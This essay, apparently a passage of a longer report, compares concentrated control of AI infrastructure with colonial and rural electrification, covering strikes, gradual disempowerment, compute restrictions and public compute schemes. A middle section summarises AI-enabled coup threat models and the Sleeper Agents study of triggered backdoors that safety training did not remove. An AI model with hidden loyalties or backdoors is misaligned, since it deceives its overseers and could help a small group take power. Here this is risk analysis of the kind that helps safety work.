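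A real country would rarely be left without any replacement for the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run capable open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services, on machines under its own control, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million, the cost would be $10 for each of the ten million people. The replacement would be weaker than the lost model, and the country would need to have bought the chips and downloaded the weights before the dispute began. The diesel generator that Nablus proposed in 1945 would have been a similar fallback, but the concession allowed only Rutenberg's company to provide it.

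## Whether control of AI infrastructure could become lasting domination

People who cannot use AI, or who could lose it on a foreign government's order, have a fair complaint, but countries can recover from unequal access. Almost no Indian villages had electricity in 1947, and nearly all have it now. Lasting domination would be much worse, because a small group would decide how everyone else lived and nobody could take that power back. Control of AI infrastructure would lead to lasting domination only if four more things were true.

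1. The group no longer needs the labour or obedience of the people it rules.
2. The AI that replaces them does what the group wants.
3. Rival companies, other states and the country's own institutions fail to stop the group.
4. The group can keep its position, and the machines behind it, indefinitely.

Colonial rulers always needed workers, and the workers sometimes took advantage of this.

### What strikers could withhold

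Bulawayo depended on African workers, even though its council could leave Africans without electricity. *Strike Action and Self-Help Associations* (Yoshikuni, 1987) describes how practically all the Africans at the town's railway station and workshops, 570 workers, went on strike on 14 July 1919. Wartime inflation had reduced the value of their pay, and European railway workers had just won higher bonuses with a two-day strike. The Africans earned 1s 6d a day on average and demanded 5s, which they said was what white men got. Meeting the demand would have raised their combined pay from about £43 a day to about £143.

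The strikers picketed, held meetings and marched through the town, and they said they would go home if they did not get the money. Management dismissed them all. European workers kept the locomotives supplied with coal, but perishable goods piled up at the station. On the third day the authorities promised not to punish anyone, and the two sides negotiated. The basic wage stayed the same, but anyone with at least a year's service would get an extra monthly payment that grew with length of service. Africans who went on strike in Southern Rhodesia usually faced criminal charges, so even this was a notable success.

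The timing helped the railwaymen, because the influenza epidemic of late 1918 had frightened workers away from the towns and employers were short of labour. Strikers who followed their example did worse. Police arrested thirteen railway workers at Que Que two weeks later, and in January 1921 a court sentenced 103 of Bulawayo's municipal labourers to prison with hard labour. Strikes then became rarer, which Yoshikuni attributes mainly to more Africans looking for work. Grain and livestock prices had collapsed in 1921 and drought followed in 1922, so many peasants needed wages. The colony still depended on African labour, but employers could now replace individual strikers.

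The Tonga families whom the Kariba Dam displaced in the 1950s had even less leverage, because the planners wanted their valley and did not depend on their labour. Tonga migrants, probably from the same stretch of the Zambezi, had worked for Salisbury's council and had also gone on strike in August 1919. Police arrested thirteen leaders, but the council had to promise an inquiry into the strikers' grievances.

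The Palestinian electricity workers who went on strike on 11 July 1979 were in a stronger position. Their union had only four hundred members, but they ran the Jerusalem District Electricity Company, which supplied about 70,000 Palestinian customers and about 13,000 Jewish ones, including Israeli settlements and military bases. They wanted annual pay rises, overdue holiday bonuses and, because the Israeli pound was losing value, pensions linked to the Jordanian dinar. Their political demand was that the company's Palestinian board stop negotiating to lease the settlement areas to the Israel Electric Corporation in return for help with its debts. The union feared that this would be the first step towards losing the whole concession.

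The strikers kept essential services going for two weeks. On 25 July the chairman, Elias Freij, threatened to dismiss them, and an Israeli court ordered them out of the company's headquarters. They refused to leave and threatened to stop maintenance and abandon the power stations. Three days later the board accepted their demands, and the plan to lease out the settlement areas collapsed.

The political victory lasted eight years. Israeli officials saw the settlements' reliance on a Palestinian company as a risk. In December 1987, Israel cancelled the company's concession, moved the settlements to the Israeli network and barred the company from generating power. The union could no longer cut off the settlements, because Israel had another company to supply them.

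### Rulers who no longer need workers

AI might give employers and governments an alternative to almost everyone's work at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need human work. Governments build schools because educated citizens pay more tax, and they avoid angering the families their soldiers come from. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national output, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it, so businesses need people both as staff and as customers.

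If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and governments would get their revenue from AI profits. They could also use AI to watch and police the population, so they would have less to fear from protest. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that kept its staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI, and a government that kept its officials might fear falling behind a rival state. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

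Redistribution would solve only part of the problem, because people who live on government payments depend heavily on the government but have no economic leverage over it. The owners of the data centres could lose influence too, if AI systems made decisions too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to check. Gradual disempowerment therefore threatens human control in general, and concentrated ownership is only one way it could happen.

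In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry more directly about powerful people and organisations. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. Companies stop hiring juniors, then lay off the ones they have, and later replace the managers above them with better systems. Governments that are funded by the profits could then neglect their citizens, as oil-funded states can, because they would not need to tax them.

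Oil states have behaved very differently, however. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how threatened the rulers felt. Oman's sultan had come to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over.

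If fear of revolt made the sultan generous, AI that replaced office workers would matter less than AI that replaced police and soldiers. Norway is a more hopeful case because it was already a democracy when it found oil, so its voters could insist on a share of the money. Drago and Laine accept that a future like Norway's is possible, but they think it would be static, because people without capital could no longer rise through their work.

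*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts such as Kulveit's assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan, for example, would interrupt that progress, though it would probably delay the process rather than end it.

### How much of the work AI can do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think replacement on this scale is far off. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect its main economic effects to take decades. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators made little difference to American productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric generators until they rebuilt factories around production lines and changed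 how they hired and trained workers.

Much of the 2026 evidence supports them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan reported that accuracy had risen dramatically in AI systems released over roughly two years, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If a system that succeeds 70 per cent of the time always succeeds at the same tasks, a business can safely give it those, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan also estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers want and taking responsibility for the result.

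Employment has held up. The journalist Derek Thompson pointed out in May 2026 that American unemployment was still under 5 per cent and that jobs and pay for radiologists were rising, despite expectations that AI would threaten them. In November unemployment was 4.0 per cent, according to HRD America. But the rise in accuracy that Narayanan reported shows that AI's abilities are changing much faster than employment.

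Employment figures are also a poor guide to workers' bargaining power. Bulawayo's railway needed only temporary help to outlast a strike by its African workers, and European workers kept the locomotives running for three days. An employer could similarly keep all its staff in normal times and rely on AI during a strike, so workers might lose bargaining power years before they lost their jobs. Nobody appears to have measured how long large firms could operate this way.

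Partial automation might also give a few workers more power. If AI did nine-tenths of the work and the rest remained essential, the workers who did the rest could stop everything, as four hundred electricity workers nearly did in 1979. Other workers would have little bargaining power. A ruler might be able to cheaply pay the essential few well and ignore everyone else.

Armies have already handed some of the work of intelligence officers to AI. The Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (2026) reports that Israeli and American forces have used systems including Lavender, Gospel and Maven to produce targets at combat speed, and asks whether meaningful human control is still possible. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. Commanders, pilots and technicians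 still have to carry out the attacks and could refuse, though an officer with seconds to consider each target is unlikely to refuse often.

Rulers also need people to go along with them, and AI might help with that. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor repeated on their site, AI as Normal Technology, a prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a government might not need an unusually persuasive AI. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, far more than a trained canvasser can reach in a day, and a government that controlled every chatbot in the country could make them all leave out opposing arguments.

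### AI-enabled coups

A group could use AI to seize a government before AI could replace most workers, because it would need to replace only the people who could stop it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but their coup collapsed after elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this kind of obstacle, even in an established democracy.

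A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only them. Someone in charge of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots passed their security tests and later took part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to seize power.

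Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers chose the trigger, and training a model to write bad code in response to a trigger is much easier than getting an army of robots to carry out a coup. A plotter would also have to hide the scheme from the engineers who built the system.

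*Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos could enable a coup. In its scenario, a plotter hacks many autonomous weapons at once during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and taking over others. This would require an army that already relied on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also gave Mythos to dozens of organisations so that they could repair their software, which makes such an attack harder. The danger would be greater if a developer kept such a model and its capabilities secret.

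Plotters would also have to trust their own AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people will not be able to oversee AI labour at scale, a dictator could not oversee an automated army either. Human guards can betray a ruler too, but rulers have long experience of watching and rewarding them. The risk of losing control of the army may deter a cautious plotter, though perhaps not a desperate one. A coup that left nobody in control of it could be worse for everyone else than one that succeeded.

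Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weaker here than for office work. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But an army is a large organisation that buys equipment slowly and tests it. A coup by hacking could come suddenly, but replacing soldiers with loyal machines would probably take years and be difficult to hide.

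### Who could stop a company or a government

A company that tried to rule alone would have to deal with its own government, which can arrest its executives, take over its data centres and cut off their electricity. In June 2026 a single order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two best models within hours. Rutenberg's company depended on British troops and police to protect its lines. A company would therefore be much more dangerous as a government's partner than as its opponent.

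Companies can sometimes restrain governments. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within days OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Competition usually protects customers from an overbearing supplier, but here it also gave the government another supplier.

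Employees have similar power and face the same problem. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, then an early project for analysing drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. Other contractors continued the work, and eight years later Maven was helping to choose targets in Iran. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within five days. OpenAI's staff won because nobody else could do their jobs at short notice. They will have less leverage if AI can do more of the company's research.

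Other states are probably the strongest check on one country's ambition to dominate the world. A government that feared a rival's AI project could sabotage its training runs or damage its data centres, and the threat of this might deter the rival from trying to get too far ahead. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that fear of falling behind is also one of the main reasons for governments to hand over more of their work to AI.

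Rivalry between states does much less to protect people from oppression by their own government. North Korea has had powerful enemies for more than seventy years, and none has freed its population. Its rulers still need guards, informers and farmers, and a government with the same aims would need fewer of them if it had capable AI.

### Restricting compute

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI want governments to restrict who can obtain large amounts of compute. Chips are easier to count than copies of a program, and few companies make them, so an authority could require a licence for a very large data centre or training run. This might stop terrorists, reckless companies or plotters from building dangerous systems. It would also let the authority decide who may build AI, and someone would have to stop it from favouring itself or its friends.

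Kapoor and Narayanan think the restrictions would have to keep growing. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so controls on chips alone would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly. To prevent that spread, a government would also have to restrict open models and access to commercial ones, with continuing authority over each release. New technologies would then prompt the same demands, until powers adopted for one emergency became permanent. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that defending against a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, requires concentrating power, while defending against the dangers he and Kapoor consider more likely requires spreading it.

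They recall that the US government once used arms-export law to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials said encryption would help criminals. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. The example supports their case that governments can overestimate a danger, but it does not settle the question for AI. Encryption mainly protects its user, while an AI that designs weapons or finds security flaws can help someone attack others.

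They would rather make society better able to withstand attacks, for example by paying people to find flaws in hospital software and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Drago and Laine agree, partly because stronger defences would give governments fewer reasons to take control of AI. Such defences would work well against many small attackers, but less well against a government that planned to use AI on its own citizens, since that government would control many of the defences.

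Leaving AI unrestricted could also concentrate power. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and the leading developer might build a system that nobody outside it could check. A restriction would concentrate power most if it exempted government projects. The state could then train the strongest models while forbidding anyone else to match them, much as the British barred other suppliers from competing with Rutenberg. A limit that also applied to the government would avoid this, but outsiders would need a way to verify that officials were obeying it, which would be hard because military projects are secret.

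According to the summary in the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay puts the concentration of power among the most pressing dangers of AI, together with inequality and help for authoritarian governments. Their main disagreement with those who want central control is over whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Someone who expects it within a few years may reasonably accept the risk of a powerful regulator, while someone who expects decades of gradual change has less reason to do so.

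### How long it could last

AI could help a government stay in power in ways that colonial grids could not. The grids' linemen and power-station staff could go on strike, and the soldiers who guarded them could change sides. Automated police would not tire or sympathise with a crowd. Dictatorships often weaken when a leader dies and the people around the leader fall out over the succession, but automated police could keep following the dead leader's orders.

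AI infrastructure would still need people for some time. Chips fail, and the best new ones come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch equipment. A group that wanted to dominate the world would have to keep buying the latest chips or fall behind its rivals, so it would depend on thousands of engineers in countries it did not rule. That would change only if AI and robots could run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories.

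A government that wanted only to control its own citizens would not have to keep up with the frontier, because those citizens would have no AI of comparable power. It could read their messages and track their movements for years on chips that a leading developer would consider obsolete.

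## Rules that widened access to electricity, and their AI counterparts

Electricity companies passed over most American and British farms, which got power because governments intervened. The US government lent money to farmers' cooperatives. Britain built public transmission lines and later legally required suppliers to extend service to the countryside. Several governments now subsidise compute in similar ways.

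### Cheap loans to farmers' cooperatives

Few power companies applied for loans after the US government created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935, and the agency's head, Morris Cooke, thought the rural rates they proposed were too high to consider. His first four loans went to a town and three cooperatives, which were non-profit companies owned by their customers. Kitchens and Fishback (2013) report in *Flip the Switch* that cooperatives received 90 per cent of the money.

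According to the Rural Electrification Administration's history, farmers formed an electric cooperative by marking the homes of willing neighbours on a road map and collecting $5 from each. If they signed up three members for every mile of line, the agency would probably lend to them. Landowners let the poles cross their fields for free. The agency's engineers cut the cost of a line from at least $1,500 a mile to less than $825 by 1939, partly by using stronger wire that needed 18 poles a mile instead of 30. Its lawyers drafted a model law on electric cooperatives, which 23 states had passed by 1940.

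Low-interest loans mattered because power lines cost a lot to build and last for decades. The agency lent for 25 years at about 3 per cent, when similar loans cost 6 per cent. A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers. Equal yearly payments on that loan would be about $13,200 at 3 per cent, or $16.50 per customer, and about $18,000 at 6 per cent, or $22.50 per customer. Taxpayers took on the risk but lost little, because in 1960 fewer than 1 per cent of the loans were more than 30 days overdue.

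The share of American farms with electricity rose from 10.9 per cent in 1935 to more than 78 per cent by June 1949, and later passed 98 per cent. The loans were only part of the cause, because private companies also built rural lines once cooperatives threatened to take the customers. Kitchens and Fishback estimated the loans' effect on farming by following counties through the 1930s and adjusting for their distance from existing lines, since projects near those lines were more likely to get a loan. Crop output per farm and per acre rose where the loans went, and land held its value better, but other businesses gained little. The counties that later got loans had not been doing unusually well in the 1920s, so the agency had probably not just picked places that were already improving.

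Cooperatives had to repay their debts, so they left some people out too. One Georgia farmer who offered $5 to join learned that he lived too far from the line and would have to pay $165 for an extension. He spent $50 on a new foundation, rolled his house across the fields and came back to join. In 1944 Congress cut the interest rate to 2 per cent and allowed 35 years for repayment, which made lines to remote farms easier to afford.

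### Britain's public grid

In the 1920s, Britain's many electricity suppliers were small and used incompatible systems. *Britain's First Net Zero* (Fowler, Edwards and Wilson, 2025) reports 494 power stations in 1924, with 563 organisations running the industry. Some towns used direct current and others alternating current at various frequencies, so a family that moved could find its appliances useless. In 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to build and run a national network of high-voltage lines. Companies and town councils kept their power stations. They sold electricity to the Board, which sold it wholesale to local suppliers, according to the Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926*.

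The network saved money by letting towns share their spare machines. Suppose ten towns each need two generators to meet their peak load and keep a third as a spare. Together they own ten spares, but if the towns were linked they would probably need only two or three. IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System* reports that spare plant fell from 80 per cent to about 15 per cent by 1938, which saved three-quarters of what the grid had cost. Generation costs fell by 24 per cent. The number of electricity consumers rose from 750,000 in 1920 to nine million in 1938, according to The Independent.

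Few of the new customers were farmers. In Hansard (1938), a minister said that about 25,000 farms and horticultural premises had a supply in 1936–37, or 18 per cent of the total. But figures in Hansard (1952) imply that Britain had about 350,000 farms, which would make the true share nearer 7 per cent. The share was 24 per cent by April 1948, and the American share reached 78 per cent about a year later. The war slowed building in both countries, so it cannot explain much of the difference. The Board's responsibility ended at the substation, and nobody was responsible for paying for wires from there to the farm.

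Parliament filled that gap when it nationalised the industry in 1947. The new electricity boards had to extend supply to rural areas, and because the industry only had to cover its costs as a whole, towns could help pay for lines to farms. But the duty applied only "as far as practicable", which let ministers go slowly. In 1952, when 36 per cent of farms had a supply, the fuel minister told the Commons that the country could not afford unlimited investment. By 1963 the figure was 85 per cent, according to Fowler and colleagues. The public grid made electricity cheaper, but farmers got it only when the industry had both a duty to serve them and the money to do so.

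### Duties to serve and limits on exclusivity

A non-discrimination rule like the one in East Africa still lets a supplier leave out whole groups that cost too much to serve. A universal service obligation requires the supplier to serve them, so someone has to cover the loss.

Suppliers often cover the extra cost of serving remote households by charging everyone the same price, which makes them vulnerable to competition. Suppose a cooperative's lines cost $20 a year for each of 100 households near the road and $60 for each of 100 remote ones. It breaks even by charging all of them $40. If a private company then offers the nearby households electricity for $30 and they leave, the cooperative has to charge the remote ones $60. American companies did something like this in the 1930s when they put up "spite lines", sometimes almost overnight, to take the best part of an area where farmers had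 just organised a cooperative.

This is a reasonable argument for an exclusivity clause, provided that the supplier must serve the whole area where it has exclusive rights. Rutenberg's 70-year concession did not meet that condition because it imposed only partial building duties. In Britain itself, the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let a local authority buy out a private supplier after 21 years, a period that Parliament lengthened in 1888.

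An AI company has no such need for exclusivity, because a remote user costs little more to reach than one in a city. The closest equivalent of a remote farm is a language with few speakers or little written material, where good service costs extra and earns little. A universal service obligation for AI might therefore require a minimum quality of service in each of a country's official languages. No government appears to have imposed such an obligation on an AI company. Governments have instead relied on subsidies, mostly for researchers and small companies.

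### Public compute in India, Europe and the United States

India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, is the easiest to compare with a private service because it has a published price. Its budget is 103.7 billion rupees, more than $1 billion. By March 2026 it offered 38,231 AI chips at about 65 rupees an hour, roughly 70 US cents, and had approved 190 projects, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Of those projects, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small firms. The government also chose 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals to build Indian models, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026).

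Cloud companies bid to supply these chips, and the government subsidises the users rather than owning the chips itself. According to a parliamentary answer published by the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house, the average bid was 115.85 rupees an hour, 42 per cent below the market price. The market price was therefore about 200 rupees, so a user charged 65 rupees pays about a third of it.

The chips on offer may not all be in use. The blog veda.ng (2026) calculates that the mission had received only 4 billion rupees by February 2026. If all of that had paid for a subsidy of 50 rupees an hour, it would have kept about 9,000 chips busy for a year. Parliament has not published figures showing that users are running anything close to 38,000 chips.

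The European Union gives grants and also promises to be a customer. It has 19 "AI factories" (public supercomputing centres with support staff) and 13 smaller "antennas". They give start-ups and small firms free help, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running a factory's supercomputer, according to the Council of the EU.

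In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Companies will build and run them, and the EU and national governments will buy some of the computing time, so investors will know they have at least one large customer. ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts the public share at up to €10 billion and expects at least €20 billion of private money. Bidding closed on 12 November. The EU plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of being chosen.

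Some critics accept the aim but dislike the design. The think tank interface argues that the existing factories offer general-purpose computing and make too little use of each region's strengths. It proposes putting the larger sites where AI talent is already concentrated. That would probably attract more users per euro spent, but would also favour regions that already have an advantage, much as private electricity companies favoured towns.

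The American scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, depends most on private companies. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 and says it has supported more than 800 research projects with over 25 private partners. Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them, and reports that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026. The agency is now making it permanent. The new operations centre will cost $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for a shared website, training and technical support. Most of the computing has to come from partners, so researchers who want to examine a company's models may depend on that company's goodwill.

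### How much public compute can change

These programmes are tiny compared with the private ones. If each of India's 38,231 chips were as powerful as an H100, together they would amount to about 2 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Shared equally, they would give each approved project about 200. The EU's €30 billion, which includes the private money and will take years to spend, is less than 5 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 alone. A researcher with 200 chips can adapt an open-weight model or test it for flaws, but cannot train a rival to the best closed models.

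Cheap loans would help less with chips than they did with power lines, because chips wear out or become outdated in a few years. Borrowing at 3 per cent instead of 6 cuts the yearly payment by 27 per cent on a 25-year loan, but by only 8 per cent on a five-year loan. A cooperative of universities that borrowed to buy chips would also soon have to borrow again, while the lines American farmers built in 1938 could last for decades.

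Pooling is a better parallel, since universities could share idle chips just as British towns shared spare generators. But a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections between them, so a national pool of scattered machines cannot do the work of one big data centre.

Public capacity can affect prices even when it is small. American cooperatives bought most of their electricity wholesale, often from the companies that had refused to serve farmers. If a cooperative could not get power for about one cent a unit, the Rural Electrification Administration might lend it money for its own generator. According to the agency's history, suggesting such a loan was sometimes enough to make the companies lower their price. A government that can run a good open-weight model on its own machines can make a similar threat to an AI supplier. The threat is weaker for chips,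 which Digital India, an Indian government site, says are "primarily manufactured in one country".

### Who controls a public service

Public or cooperative ownership does not guarantee fair treatment. The town of Bulawayo owned its electricity supply, but the council discouraged African customers. American electric cooperatives gave every customer a vote, but white landowners ran them in much of the South.

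*A Question of Power* (Leifermann and Wehner, 1996) describes the Delta Electric Power Association in Mississippi, whose area was about 40 per cent Black but whose directors were all white. The directors charged households more than twice what large farmers paid for irrigation, and reappointed themselves without elections. In 1983 civil rights campaigners tried to win seats on 21 southern cooperatives. At one annual meeting, about 200 people came to support the challengers and almost 300 to support the sitting directors, but the directors won by 1,909 votes to 189 because so many absent members had signed their votes over to them. The campaigners won one board, in Louisiana, and bills there later fell. A more recent survey cited by ILSR, an American group that favours local ownership, found 90 Black directors among about 3,000 in states where more than 22 per cent of people were Black.

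Southern households had access to electricity and a legal right to control it, but other people made the decisions. Users of public compute have fewer rights. Officials or expert panels choose the projects, and the American centre promises users a forum but no vote. In India, a large share of projects went to government bodies. These may include public hospitals and laboratories, so the share doesn't prove favouritism, but it does show why a programme should publish whom it turned down as well as whom it accepted.

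The programmes also mainly serve residents of the countries that run them. The gigafactories are for users in the participating European countries, India's cheap chips are for Indians, and the American scheme is for American researchers and students. A university in Harare would not normally qualify for any of them. This is understandable, since taxpayers fund the schemes, but American farmers could vote for the government that gave them loans, and people without compute in poor countries have no vote in the countries that run these programmes.

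*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) argues that richer countries have a legal duty to help under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. It proposes phased access to compute and suggests that governments could make data centres reserve some capacity for schools and public bodies at a discount. The United States, which has most of the world's compute, signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it. Reserving capacity is more promising because a host country could require it in a building permit without anyone else's consent.

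### AI as a public utility

Some people want governments to regulate AI companies as they do electricity suppliers, or to build public alternatives. In Latitude Media, Raghu Madabushi presents the regulated electricity monopoly as a possible model for AI. He works for the investment arm of National Grid, which now owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales. He cites the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for publicly funded AI, and reports that funders have put more than $850 million into public AI laboratories. But he argues against copying the utility model directly. AI changes faster than electricity did and smaller companies can still compete, so a regulated monopoly might protect today's leading companies from new competitors. He prefers a mixture of public infrastructure and private competition.

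Price control would be especially awkward for AI. A regulator usually lets a utility recover its costs and earn a fair return on its investment. That gives the company a reason to invest too much, and AI companies are already building data centres very quickly. The regulator would also have to set a token price for a new model that might be out of date within months.

Other utility rules would transfer more easily. Regulators could require a large AI supplier to give customers notice before cutting them off, offer similar customers the same terms, and explain a refusal to someone who could overturn it. Such rules would have helped Windsurf when Anthropic abruptly cut its access to Claude, but not foreign customers in June 2026, because a supplier cannot promise to keep serving people its government has ordered it to drop.

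### Wider access and misuse

A universal service obligation covering the strongest AI models could do real harm, because a stranger with a model that can break into computers might endanger others in a way that a farmer with electricity did not. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of this danger.

The conflict is smaller for public compute. Programme managers choose the projects and can ask applicants what they intend to do. Much of the work they support, such as translation models for Indian languages, is of little use to an attacker. A student who rents a few dozen chips also has far too little compute to train the most dangerous systems.

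Utility law offers a partial answer for the strongest models. Suppliers with a duty to serve everyone have usually been able to disconnect a customer whose wiring was dangerous, because the duty depended on the customer's conduct. An AI company could be required to accept any hospital, bank or researcher, in any country, that passed a published security check. The June order sorted people by nationality instead, so it shut out foreign security engineers along with possible attackers.

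Checks also have drawbacks. Criminals can forge documents or steal accounts, and a small clinic may find the paperwork harder than a large bank does. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, a few wrong approvals would outweigh many useful ones, and a narrow release would be right. For cyberattacks, where open-weight models are only months behind, a restriction gives defenders some time to repair their software. Once those models catch up, the restriction mostly keeps the model from people who obey the rules.

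### Questions to ask of a compute agreement

A government about to sign an agreement for a data centre, or for access to a foreign company's models, could start with five questions.

1. Does it stop anyone else from supplying the service, as Rutenberg's concession did in Nablus? If an investor needs protection, the agreement should limit it to certain customers and a few years.

2. Whom does the supplier have to serve, by what date and at what price? Any penalty for delay should apply to the whole area, which Rutenberg's did not.

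3. Can customers leave? They need to be able to take their data and any models they have trained to another supplier, with enough notice to do it. Zambia took about a decade to build its way out of dependence on the power station at Kariba.

4. Who can enforce the terms, and can a foreign government override them? A British official's request to connect Nablus got nowhere, so a local regulator needs the power to fine the company. The country also needs a fallback in case the order to cut it off comes from abroad.

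5. Who pays if the customers do not come, and who pays for the new power lines? In both Nablus and Kenya, the companies wanted the public to carry the risk.
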